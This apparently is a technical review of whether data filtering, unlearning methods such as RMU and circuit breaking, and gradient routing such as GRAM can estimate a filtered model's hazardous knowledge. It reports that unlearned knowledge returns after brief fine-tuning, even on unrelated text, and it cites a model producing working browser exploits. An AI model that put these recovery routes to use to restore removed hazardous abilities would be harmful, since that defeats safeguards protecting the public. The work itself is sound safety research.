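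Influence scores are meant to find the kind of text that a hazard classifier misses, but nobody appears to have used them to do this and then shown by retraining that the text mattered. The closest experiment is Dai and colleagues' work on grammar. Even a perfect ranking might not lead to a better filter. If the highest-scoring documents were mostly ordinary chemistry lessons and troubleshooting guides, the developer would have to keep them, but would at least know that filtering can't remove the skill.

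### Using attribution to write better filters

Matlin and colleagues argue for using influence scores differently, to work out what the top-ranked documents have in common. The ranking itself is useful only for the model and dataset it came from. If researchers can identify a shared property, they can turn it into a rule, test it on new data and build it into a classifier that takes little compute to run. Developers then need the scores, which take much more compute, only occasionally as a research tool.

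Their main example is the toxicity experiment. After deletion failed, Coalson and colleagues looked at the scores token by token. According to Matlin and colleagues, the document scores had mixed toxic passages with common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. Coalson's team subtracted the influence on non-toxic text and selected only dense clusters of high-scoring tokens, about 2% of the total. Penalising models of up to 1 billion parameters for learning those tokens cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10, with little loss of fluency.

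That effect is much larger than the one from deletion, but it doesn't yet support the full argument. The researchers trained the larger models on the same portion of web text they had already scored, so the experiment can't show whether the rule works on new data. They also didn't test whether an ordinary token classifier would have done as well with the same total compute. Matlin and colleagues, who report no new experiments, raise both objections themselves. They say their position fails if rules derived from attribution don't beat less compute-intensive selection methods on new data when both get the same total compute, including the compute used to discover the rules.

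For hazardous knowledge, a developer could apply the scores to documents that the topic filter let through, look for a property that the top-ranked ones share, and train small models with and without the documents that have it. The work would need some secrecy, since knowing which data build an ability could also help someone concentrate harmful skills in a model, as Matlin and colleagues warn.

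## Unlearning as a substitute for retraining

Unlearning produces an altered model that a developer can prompt, fine-tune and run on long tasks, whereas an influence score is only a number. If the altered model behaved like a filtered model, its score on a test would estimate $Q$ with less compute than retraining. Current methods for language models can lower the score to about the right level or below it, but they mostly make knowledge harder to use without removing it.

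### Exact and approximate unlearning

Much of the research on unlearning comes from privacy, where a person may have a legal right to have their data deleted from a model that has already trained on it. Unlearning is exact if the result is equivalent to retraining without the data. In the notation used earlier, an exact procedure $U$ satisfies

$$U\big(A(D, s),\, H\big) \;\overset{d}{=}\; A(D \setminus H,\, s'),$$

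where $\overset{d}{=}$ means that the two sides, which both depend on chance, have the same probability distribution over weights. Every test would then have the same expected result on both models, so exact unlearning would give $Q$ with no error except noise from the seed. The simplest exact procedure is to discard the model and retrain.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) explains that exact unlearning is impractical for large language models because of their size and because their loss has many minima. Approximate unlearning requires only that the altered model's outputs be statistically similar to those of a retrained model.

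Safety researchers have also changed the goal of unlearning. Their forget set is a curated sample of the subject to be removed, which the model may never have trained on, whereas in privacy work it is the actual data to delete. The method succeeds if the model does badly on that subject, even after attempts to restore the ability, and still does well on everything else. A method can meet that standard without producing anything like a model trained on filtered data.

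### How RMU scrambles a subject

*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) calls representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) one of the most widely used unlearning methods. RMU comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), the paper that also introduced the WMDP questions. It works on activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a model passes to the next. It fixes a random direction $u$ and a length $c$, then fine-tunes the model to minimise

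$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{t \in \text{forget}}\,\lVert h(t) - c\,u \rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha\; \mathbb{E}_{t \in \text{retain}}\,\lVert h(t) - h_0(t) \rVert^2.$$

Here $h(t)$ is the altered model's activation at one chosen layer for token $t$, and $h_0(t)$ is the original model's. The first term pushes the activations for every token of hazardous text towards the same meaningless point, so later layers receive little useful information. The second term keeps activations on ordinary text close to their original values, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. RMU changes the weights of only three layers.

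The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after RMU, as reported in *The WMDP Benchmark*.

| Model | WMDP-Bio before | WMDP-Bio after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 | 31.2 | 58.1 | 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 | 30.7 | 72.6 | 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 | 34.0 | 68.2 | 67.1 |

Three older methods did worse on Zephyr-7B. They left its WMDP-Bio score between 44% and 60% and lowered its MMLU score by 7 to 17 points.

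The paper that introduced RMU acknowledged that the method "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it changes so few layers. But simple classifiers trained on the altered models' activations could barely recover the right answers, which seemed to suggest the knowledge was gone.

### Scores on the removed subject

*Forget What Comes Next* treats 25% on WMDP, the score from random guessing, as the right target for unlearning. That is a reasonable goal for a safeguard but probably the wrong one for an estimate of $Q$. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* still scored 40% to 41% on the full WMDP-Bio benchmark, probably helped by educated guesses. The three models in the table scored well above that study's unfiltered model before unlearning and about 6 to 10 points below its filtered models afterward, which suggests that RMU also disrupted their ability to make such guesses.

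That comparison mixes different models, but O'Brien and colleagues also made a matched one by applying circuit breaking to the unfiltered counterpart of their filtered models. Circuit breaking adds small adapters at several layers and trains them to push activations on hazardous text to right angles with the original ones, while keeping activations on harmless text the same. The direction of the error depended on the form of the test. The circuit-broken model scored slightly lower than the filtered models on multiple-choice questions and slightly higher on the cloze version, where the model can't see the options.

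*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) was the first benchmark to compare unlearned language models directly with models that had never trained on the data to be forgotten. The researchers fine-tuned models on 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors, then tried to make them forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. For each question, they calculated the probability the model assigned to several wrong answers relative to a right one. They then used a statistical test to compare the distribution of these ratios with the distribution from a model that had never trained on the authors to be forgotten. The test gives a low p-value if the two models are clearly different.

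None of four simple methods passed at the usual 0.05 threshold when used to make a model forget two authors. Some passed when there were more authors to forget, but they left the models useless. MUSE, another benchmark from 2024, extended the comparison to six properties, including whether a model can still recite the removed text and whether it remains usable after repeated removal requests.

Newer methods soon did better on TOFU. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a p-value of 0.99 after unlearning two authors, with almost no loss of other abilities. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) compares seven methods, one of which passed at a threshold of 0.1 in three model families while leaving the models almost as useful as before.

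A pass is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a high p-value means only that the test found no difference. With two authors there are 40 questions, and the test compares the share of questions below each possible value of the ratio. At the 0.05 threshold, it detects a difference only if those shares differ somewhere by at least about

$$1.36 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{40}} \approx 0.30.$$

On the small set, two models could differ noticeably on a quarter of the questions and still pass. With 20 authors and 400 questions, the smallest detectable gap falls to about 0.10. The early failures are therefore more informative than the later passes on the small set.

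General abilities are easier to match. In *Forgetting-MarI* (2025), a GPT-2 model trained only on the retained data scored 48% on a set of easy science questions. All but one of the unlearned models scored 45% to 46%, and the other scored 24%. A close score rules out gross damage, but it doesn't measure what a model still retains from the removed data.

### Harmless questions and supplied text

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use a supplied abstract and the circuit-broken ones could not, because a filtered model has never learned to treat hazardous text differently from other text. Circuit breaking may therefore be the better safeguard when hazardous text is supplied, but a circuit-broken model is a poor substitute for a filtered one. A developer who used a circuit-broken model to estimate how a filtered model would perform with a search tool could get a badly misleading answer.

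Scrambling also spreads to nearby harmless subjects. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, RMU preserved performance on college biology but greatly reduced it on introductory virology and computer security. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) found severe damage to harmless knowledge closely related to the removed subject. Even the biology parts of MMLU were too coarse to reveal this damage.

*Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) looked for such damage systematically. After RMU, the average quality score for answers to one set of test questions fell from 7.8 to 4.5, a large drop for a model that looked nearly undamaged on standard benchmarks. On a second set, which an automated search had selected for failures, the score fell from 7.7 to 1.0, and many answers were nonsense. This second result therefore describes the worst cases rather than typical ones.

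Filtering also damages some neighbouring knowledge. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, for example, token filtering slightly weakened the models' knowledge of biology. Researchers would have to give the same borderline questions to a filtered model and an unlearned one to tell how much of the damage is specific to unlearning. A developer who judged the side effects of filtering by testing an unlearned model might reject a filter that would have done little harm.

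### How fast the knowledge returns

Rathi and Radford compared how much medical text an RMU model and filtered models of the same design needed to match the unfiltered twin's loss on medical papers. The RMU model started with substantially higher loss than the filtered models, so by that measure it seemed to have the least medical knowledge. But at 1.8 billion parameters, it needed only one-thirteenth as many tokens to match the twin as the model trained with a placeholder in place of medical tokens, and a third as many as the model trained with loss masking. Its loss dropped steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began, while the filtered models' loss fell more gradually.

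The gap between RMU and filtering widened as the models grew. However, document filtering withstood only 1.5 times as many tokens of further training as RMU. O'Brien and colleagues found that document filtering withstood over ten times as much further training as circuit breaking and similar methods. The difference may come partly from measuring loss instead of answers to questions, and partly from the medical sentences that Rathi and Radford's document filter left in the data.

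Quick recovery may mean that the knowledge is still there, or just that the model is good at learning the subject again. Training on unrelated text can distinguish these explanations because it can't teach the missing facts. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary encyclopaedia text, the circuit-broken models quickly regained their knowledge of hazardous biology, while the filtered models' scores did not change. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) found that training on unrelated data almost completely restored performance after RMU and an older method. In both cases, the knowledge must have survived the unlearning.

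O'Brien and colleagues also found that models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted some attacks better than models with either one alone. This makes sense if filtering reduces what a model knows and circuit breaking interferes with its use of what remains.

### Identical answers from different weights

Perhaps models unlearned with current methods recover the removed capability quickly only because they imitate a filtered model badly. Lee and colleagues tested this by making the imitation almost perfect. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another, the "oracle", on the English alone. Then they fine-tuned the bilingual model to match the oracle's next-token probabilities on both languages, until the difference between the two models' predictions was close to zero.

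When Lee and colleagues trained both models on Korean again, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the oracle did. They saw the same pattern in a second experiment, where the model was supposed to keep addition and subtraction but forget multiplication and division. A third model, which also learned to copy the oracle's outputs but started from random weights, relearned at about the oracle's speed.

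The two copies gave nearly the same answers as the oracle, but their different histories determined how fast they relearned. No test of answers on those kinds of text could have told them apart. The models were small and the forgotten skills broad, so the effect might be larger or smaller for a narrow subject in a large model. But the experiment shows that a closer match on outputs is not enough by itself.

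The experiment that rescaled the weights of the *Deep Ignorance* models showed that relearning speed isn't a direct measure of knowledge. A better test would check whether the model recovers particular facts that it wasn't taught again.

### Whether the facts are still in the weights

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built such a test. They define removal by asking whether the weights would be any different if the fact had been different. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, and unlearning had really removed the date, the unlearned model should look the same apart from chance. Formally, the mutual information between the unlearned weights $U(\theta)$ and the answer $Y$ must be zero:

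$$I\big(U(\theta);\, Y\big) = 0.$$

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger approximated it. They chose facts that are nearly impossible to guess from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. If it got the remaining facts right, it must have retained them, because the retraining didn't supply them.

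For facts learned in pretraining, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. This held for RMU and two other methods, and for history, general exam questions and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Most of the knowledge was still there, even after allowing for the lucky guesses included in the 88%. If the original model scored 80% on four-option questions, for instance, an unlearned model at 88% of that would score about 70%, which is 83% of the original's margin above chance.

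Making the unlearning stronger didn't solve the problem. On the history questions, Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until the model's accuracy on material it was supposed to keep had fallen to 25%, but they could still recover the dates that RMU was meant to remove.

They also tested a model that had never learned the facts, which were randomly generated birthdays. Its best score after the same retraining was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A filtered model should behave roughly this way, and the result suggests that the retraining itself taught almost nothing about the test questions.

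When Deeb and Roger taught the birthdays to a model by fine-tuning and then applied unlearning, two of the three methods left it with less than 35% accuracy after retraining, close to the level of a model that had never seen them. Knowledge from fine-tuning may be shallower and easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. If so, good results on the invented authors in benchmarks like TOFU are weak evidence of how well unlearning would work on virology, which a model learns throughout pretraining.

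The test can prove that knowledge remains but not that it is gone, because each fact might be hidden separately, so recovering some wouldn't reveal the others. It also works only for independent facts. Deeb and Roger give coding as an example of a skill the test can't cover, since practice on some problems helps with the rest. The same would apply to troubleshooting experiments or planning an attack on a computer network.

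### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

The randomly initialised copy in Lee and colleagues' experiment suggests a remedy. Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. If the teacher has gone through unlearning and the student starts from random weights, the student learns the capabilities that appear in the teacher's outputs but not those that remain only in the teacher's weights.

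Lee and colleagues tried this with three unlearning methods, including RMU. The students relearned the forgotten skills much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The result depended on the quality of the teacher. In the arithmetic experiment, the RMU teacher had 62% accuracy on the skills to keep and 6.8% on those to forget, while the teacher made with another method, MaxEnt, had 80% and 1.3%. The RMU teacher's student was less resistant to relearning than the MaxEnt teacher's student.

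Distilling a whole model takes a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues also developed a partial version, UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\,\beta\, N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to destroy. More damage made relearning slower but took more compute to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, which could matter more than the modest saving in compute, because a real filter has to label everything.

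The results were weaker on a realistic model. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to a public 2-billion-parameter model and tested it on WMDP. UNDO made unlearning harder to reverse but lowered the model's MMLU score by about 4.9% on average, a trade-off that some other methods matched. They think the main reason is that their budget limited distillation to an amount of text equal to 0.015% of the original pretraining data. A large developer could afford much more, especially if it already planned to distil the model into a smaller one to reduce running costs.

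Distillation solves only part of the problem of estimating $Q$, because the student inherits the teacher's behaviour, including any mistakes in imitating a filtered model. MaxEnt, for example, trains a model to treat every possible next token as equally likely on forget-domain text, whereas a filtered model would make its best guesses from everything else it had learned. The student may therefore relearn about as slowly as a filtered model but still give the wrong test score.

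### Errors in both directions

An unlearned model can score lower on a test than a filtered model while retaining far more recoverable knowledge. Suppose a developer applies RMU to a finished model, sees its WMDP-Bio score fall from 75% to 31%, and concludes that filtering would have had the same effect. The filtered model might well score higher, so the developer would be overestimating how much filtering reduces the ability to answer hazardous questions. If the unlearned model then regained that ability after a little harmless training, it would be too pessimistic to conclude that filtering is equally fragile.

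Using the score just after unlearning as a lower limit on $Q$ and the score after recovery as an upper limit would hardly narrow down the answer in *Deep Ignorance*. The range would contain the right value, but it would run from slightly below the filtered models' score to almost the unfiltered twin's. The lower limit is also unreliable, because the circuit-broken model scored higher than the filtered ones on the cloze version.

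A deeper problem is that the developer chooses how strong the unlearning is. In RMU, a smaller $\alpha$ gives the scrambling more weight and usually lowers the score on the forget domain, and the developer picks a setting that looks good. The procedure doesn't show which setting would reproduce the filtered model's score. A developer could train small filtered and unfiltered models and adjust the unlearning of the unfiltered one until their scores matched, but would then have to assume that the same setting works for a much larger model.

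### Checking the estimates against retraining

Researchers can also design unlearning specifically to estimate the effect of removing data. Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *GUDA*, did this for diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. They wanted to know which group of training images, such as all the pictures of dogs, contributed most to a generated image $x$. For each group $k$, they made a copy of the model, applied unlearning to that group and calculated

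$$\text{influence of group } k = \text{ELBO}(x;\, \theta_{\text{full}}) - \text{ELBO}(x;\, \theta_{-k}),$$

where ELBO is a computable lower bound on the log-probability that the model gives to the image. A large positive value means that the full model explains the image much better than the copy without the group.

In their forgetting step, Murata and colleagues give the model noisy images from the group to be forgotten and train it to reconstruct similar images from the remaining data. A full version of this calculation has, on average, the same objective as training on the remaining data alone, but they use a simplified version.

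The estimates were checked on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, by retraining a model from scratch with each class left out in turn. The table shows how often each method agreed with retraining about which class most influenced each of 2,048 generated images.

| Method | Agreement on the top class | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| GUDA | 72.7% | 2 hours |
| DAS (gradient-based) | 71.6% | 35 hours |
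| Visual similarity | 66.2% | Under a minute |
| TRAK (gradient-based) | 11.8% | 31 hours |
| Retraining | – | 208 hours |

GUDA was about 100 times faster than retraining, and its agreement was far above the 10% expected from guessing. But it beat looking for similar images by only 6.5 points, and its lead over DAS is small enough that it could be due to chance. The choice of unlearning method mattered more. Replacing the forgetting step with a more conventional one lowered agreement to 61.9%.

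GUDA often found the most influential class but ranked the rest poorly. Across all ten classes, its rank correlation with retraining was 0.265. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since there appears to have been only one retrained model per class. These measures also don't account for the size of the effects, so they can't show whether unlearning would predict how much ability a filtered model has left.

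In a second test, with 16 artistic styles and a larger text-to-image model, GUDA's top style matched that of the comparison models for 45.6% of images, against 33.8% for visual similarity. The comparison models were all fine-tuned from one pretrained model, whose training data may already have included art in similar styles. The test therefore measures how well unlearning predicts the effect of leaving a style out of fine-tuning, not out of pretraining. A similar test for language would need models pretrained without one subject at a time, like the filtered models that Roland and colleagues trained.

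## Training abilities into removable modules

Unlearning requires finding knowledge that training has already spread across a model's weights. Gradient routing avoids this search by letting developers choose in advance where the model will store knowledge of a subject. During pretraining, text on that subject mainly changes a designated set of weights, which developers can later delete. The model should then resemble one trained without that text. With the designated weights in place, it should resemble one trained on all the data, so a single training run could provide both models needed to estimate the text's effect.

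### Routing what a model learns

In ordinary training, the gradients from each batch of text update every weight. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) block the gradients for chosen weights, depending on the text. The blocked weights still contribute to the prediction but don't learn from it. To remove a subject, they add extra neurons to some layers, route the gradients from text on that subject to those neurons throughout training, and then delete the neurons. Deletion also damages other abilities, so they repair the model with a little more training on ordinary text.

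Developers could leave out any hazardous text they can label, but Cloud and colleagues route it to designated neurons instead because of an effect they call absorption. Training on the labelled text creates features in those neurons that also help predict similar, unlabelled text. Because these features already reduce the error on the unlabelled text, the rest of the network is less likely to learn the same thing.

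In one test, they routed only 20 virology-related tokens in a model with 700 million parameters. After they deleted the target neurons, repaired the model and briefly retrained it on two hazardous-biology texts, its loss was 0.18 higher on such texts than before the deletion, but only 0.03 higher on ordinary web text. The result hardly changed when they left the 20 tokens out of the measurement, so the deleted neurons had stored more than those words. But deletion alone had raised the loss on both kinds of text by more than 1.6, so this version of the method was imprecise.

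### The core network and its modules

Roland and colleagues developed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) to replace several filtered models with one. Each layer of a standard language model contains a block of neurons called an MLP. GRAM keeps a large MLP as part of the core network and adds a small one, the module, for each sensitive subject. The output of these blocks is

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_i m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

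where $m_i$ is 1 if module $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. All the model's other weights belong to the core.

The label on each batch of training text determines which parts are active and which parts learn:

1. On general text, the core is active and learns. In some of these batches (20% in the main experiment on sensitive subjects), a randomly chosen module is also active and learns, so that the core gets used to working with or without modules.
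2. On text about a sensitive subject, the core and that subject's module are both active. The module always learns, but the core learns from only some of these batches (half of them in the same experiment).
3. The remaining modules stay off and learn nothing from the batch.
4. After training, the developer switches off or deletes the modules for any subjects the model shouldn't know.

The core therefore learns from some hazardous text. Deleting a module approximates filtering the training data only because the module learns most of what is specific to its subject.

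### Comparison with separately filtered models

Roland and colleagues first tested GRAM on children's stories, using models with 26 million parameters. Four of the 48 story topics had their own modules. They also trained five filtered models, one without any of the four topics and four that each kept one of them. When both methods kept stories about aliens and removed those about deadlines, GRAM predicted deadline stories as well as the unfiltered model had after 61% of its training, a compute ratio of 0.61. The filtered model's ratio was 0.65.

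Averaged over all the combinations, GRAM and filtering were even closer, with compute ratios of 0.77 and 0.78 on removed topics. Fine-tuning on a small sample of those topics raised the ratios to 0.86 and 0.87. The same fine-tuning raised the ratio for MaxEnt, an unlearning method, from 0.84 to 0.98.

The next test used models with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's specialised code. GRAM again roughly matched filtering on general text, on the subjects it kept and on those it removed. It produced all five ability profiles using a fifth of the training compute that filtering needed. With all four modules on, the model predicted virology papers as well as it did with only the virology module on, even though it had never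 trained with all four active.

GRAM also stayed close to filtering from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, as the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened. Roland and colleagues' blog post presents this as a trend for virology, but according to the paper, the models in this comparison kept virology and lost the other three subjects, so the result is only indirect evidence about virology. Each method also had only one run at each of the two largest sizes.

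The 5-billion-parameter GRAM model did unexpectedly well on virology, which Roland and colleagues trace to a change in how their code combined gradients from small batches. At 200 million parameters, the same change raised the compute ratio on kept subjects from 0.75 to 1.11, but the ratio on removed subjects barely changed, from 0.70 to 0.69. The change therefore widened the gap between kept and removed subjects from 0.05 to 0.42. At least in this test, GRAM gave a more stable estimate of the filtered model's performance than of the filter's effect.

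### Selective Gradient Masking on biology

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested a stricter form of gradient routing called Selective Gradient Masking, which reserves a few of the model's existing neurons and attention heads for the forget domain. Text labelled as belonging to that domain changes only the reserved weights. On some of the text labelled as harmless, the method sets the reserved weights to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. All other text trains the whole model normally.

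Shilov and colleagues trained 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia, with biology as the forget domain. They compared their method with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows compute ratios calculated from their reported compute penalties.

| Test text | Selective Gradient Masking | Weak filter | Strict filter |
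|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| General subjects | 0.95 | 1.10 | 1.15 |

The filtered models score above 1 on general subjects because they trained on more general text in place of the removed articles.

The weak filter is the fairest comparison for Selective Gradient Masking because both used the same biology labels. Selective Gradient Masking left the model with less biology knowledge than the weak filter did and damaged its knowledge of neighbouring subjects much more, so, like unlearning, it would exaggerate the filter's side effects. The exact ratios for biology are uncertain because 0.01 is slightly below the compute of the smallest model used to fit the curve.

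The model matched the filtered models much more closely on relearning speed. It needed 92 million tokens of biology text to catch up with the unfiltered twin, while the weakly filtered model needed 85 million and the strictly filtered model needed 92 million. A model altered with the unlearning method RMU needed only 13 million.

Before deletion, the model was a poor substitute for the unfiltered twin, with a compute ratio of only 0.15 on biology. It never became good at biology because too few weights could learn from the biology articles. When Shilov and colleagues reserved more neurons and let more of the shared weights learn from biology, the ratio before deletion rose to 0.70. But the ratio after deletion also rose, to 0.12, more than twice the weak filter's ratio.

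### When labels are missing

Gradient routing has its clearest advantage as a safeguard when some hazardous text is unlabelled, but in that case its results no longer predict the effect of filtering. Shilov and colleagues trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain, and left a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it. A filter that missed the same stories would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data, about 150 times as many.

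Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels in a test with 400-million-parameter models. Every part of the GRAM model was active and updated during training on unlabelled text. After module deletion, its compute ratio on the sensitive subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for a model whose training data was filtered using the same incomplete labels.

The lower ratio benefits a developer who plans to release the GRAM model with its modules deleted. But a developer who uses that model to predict the result of filtering will underestimate the filtered model's knowledge, which could make it seem safer than it is. This error would be difficult to correct because the developer may not know how many labels are missing.

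A simpler method that Roland and colleagues used as a comparison avoids this problem. They trained a core model without the labelled sensitive text, froze it, then trained a separate LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, on each subject. With the adapters off, this is a filtered model, so it has still learned from any documents that the filter missed. With half of the labels missing, the method's ratio was 0.85, the same as for filtering.

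The drawback is that the core model gets only part of the training budget. On the children's stories, this lowered its compute ratio on the core topics to 0.84, compared with 0.96 for filtering, and worsened its performance on the removed topics too. Performance also dropped when several adapters were on at once, so the combined model was a worse stand-in for the unfiltered twin.

Both groups removed labels at random, but a real classifier's misses tend to cluster. If the classifier missed an entire subtopic, the module would start with no labelled examples of that subtopic. It is unclear how much absorption would help in that case, and Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question.

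### Removing one article or a whole subject

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) applied a related idea to individual documents. The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. In each layer, every article used the same 500 shared neurons, plus its own random selection of 100 from a pool of 8,000. The shared neurons learned from all the text, but facts found in only one article tended to be stored in that article's own selection. To remove an article, the researchers ran the model with the most similar article's selection instead.

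Ghosal and colleagues checked the results against a model retrained without the target articles. Facts that the retrained model couldn't predict mostly disappeared, while those it could infer or that appeared elsewhere in its training data remained. They suggest using the same switch to measure how much any one source contributes to a model, but they haven't tested whether such measurements are reliable.

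The method would probably underestimate the effect of removing a subject one article at a time. The shared neurons are likely to learn any fact that many articles state, so the fact would remain in the model even after the researchers switched off all of those articles' own neurons. Adding up influence scores similarly underestimates the effect of removing documents that repeat one another.

The developer can avoid this by treating the whole subject as one source from the start. Ghosal and colleagues did this in a separate model, treating the seven Harry Potter books as one source. With the books' neurons switched off, the model closely matched one retrained without the books in how well it predicted the text, how well it answered questions about the text, and how fast it relearned the text.

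### Using deletion as an estimate

The developer therefore has to choose the subjects before pretraining. If testers find a worrying ability in a finished model that has no module for it, none of these methods can show what filtering would have done.

GRAM also saves more compute when there are more questions to answer. For one subject, the direct comparison takes two training runs and GRAM takes one, so it only halves the compute. With four modules, one run gives 16 combinations of subjects, each of which would otherwise need its own filtered model. A company that was going to train the model anyway would need little extra compute, but it would have to build the modules into its main product.

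The settings are another source of error. On the children's stories, GRAM's compute ratio on removed topics was 0.69 if the core never learned from text on those topics and 0.89 if it always did. The filtered models' ratio was 0.78, so the close match depended on choosing a setting between these two extremes. As with unlearning, a developer can't tell which setting is right without a filtered model for comparison. Settings tuned on small models may not suit a large one, and Roland and colleagues' trouble at 5 billion parameters came partly from reusing a setting they had tuned on smaller models.

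Methods that suppress a subject are even less suitable for estimating the effect of a filter. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, document filtering raised the loss on correct answers to medical questions by 1.27, and adding suppression during pretraining raised it by 4.09.

The evidence for GRAM and Selective Gradient Masking comes almost entirely from how well models predict text, and Shilov and colleagues say their models were too small for meaningful results on tests like WMDP. Testing the methods at a larger scale would require a company to use one of them in a major training run. Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, says it hasn't applied the method to any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will.

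## What a safety claim based on filtering needs

Suppose a developer has removed hazardous data before training and wants to conclude that the finished model cannot give dangerous help. The removal alone doesn't establish this. The argument needs six premises:

1. The filter caught enough of the hazardous data.
2. The remaining data does not teach the ability.
3. The test measures the real hazard.
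4. The testers got the best performance the model can give.
5. Later training, search tools and supplied documents do not restore the ability.
6. Results from smaller models carry over to this one.

A developer who needed all six, and was 90% sure of each independently of the others, would be only 53% sure of the conclusion.

Not every developer needs all six. If the developer has tested the filtered model at full size, results from smaller models no longer matter. The number of documents that slipped through the filter also matters less, because a good enough test would reveal whatever the model learned from them. But the safety claim then depends almost entirely on the quality of the test and the elicitation, and filtering was supposed to make up for weaknesses in both.

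### How many documents get through

If one in 10,000 documents in a training set of one billion is hazardous, the set contains 100,000 hazardous documents, and a filter that catches 99% of them leaves 1,000.

The model can learn from the 1,000 hazardous documents that the filter missed, but not from the 99,000 that it removed. The percentage caught measures the filter's performance on the original dataset, which the model never trained on. A filter that caught only 90% of 2,000 hazardous documents would leave 200, and the model would probably learn less from those than from the 1,000.

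The content of the remaining documents also matters. If each of the 1,000 states a different obscure fact, the model may learn few of them, but it is more likely to learn ten facts that each appear in 100 documents. Larger models can learn rarer facts, so the same 1,000 documents could be harmless in a small model's training data but enough for a large model to learn from.

The numbers in the example are realistic in scale. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues screened over 400 million documents. Nobody knows what share was truly hazardous, but if it was one in 10,000, their blocklist, which catches 98% of hazardous documents, would have missed about 800 of them.

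Counting the misses is difficult because they are rare. In the example, about one in a million of the remaining documents is hazardous. Someone who read 10,000 of them at random would have a 1% chance of finding one. To show with 95% confidence that the share is below one in a million, they would have to check about three million documents and find no hazardous ones. A language model could read that many, but it might miss the same kinds of documents the filter missed.

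Developers usually check something easier. Chen and colleagues read samples of the documents that Anthropic's filter had flagged and found that they matched what the team wanted to remove. This check can reveal false alarms but not misses. They also tested the classifier on labelled documents, where it scored 0.94 out of 1 on a measure that combines misses and false alarms. But those documents were machine-written, and the team suspects they were unlike real pretraining text.

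The best evidence that a filter removed enough hazardous data is that the filtered model scores lower than an otherwise identical model trained without filtering. This evidence is fairly good for the knowledge that WMDP-Bio covers, but there is hardly any for hazardous knowledge that no benchmark covers.

### What the rest of the data teaches

Models can learn grammar from indirect examples but are much worse at working out arbitrary facts. The premise that the remaining data doesn't teach the ability is therefore plausible when the ability depends on a specialised fact, but doubtful when it is a general skill.

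Cybersecurity illustrates the difficulty with skills. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that the company didn't deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks, and attributes its skill at them to general improvement. On a test involving 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Opus 5 produced 99 complete working attacks, compared with two for its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

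The comparison between the two models did not test filtering. Opus 5's pretraining data presumably included a lot of text about security, and removing that text might have made the model worse. But if the gain between the two models came from better programming and reasoning, it is hard to see which documents a filter could have removed to prevent it.

### What the tests measure

Most evidence on filtering comes from multiple-choice questions or from how well a model predicts specialist text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that WMDP-Bio measures factual knowledge, while a real biological threat may also require a model to interpret images and use software tools.

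OpenAI used a broader set of tests for gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights it published in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested the larger model on troubleshooting experiments, planning, unwritten practical knowledge and finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. After they trained it to do as well as possible, it was very capable on written questions but fell far short of human experts at finding protocol mistakes, a difference that a single biology score would have hidden.

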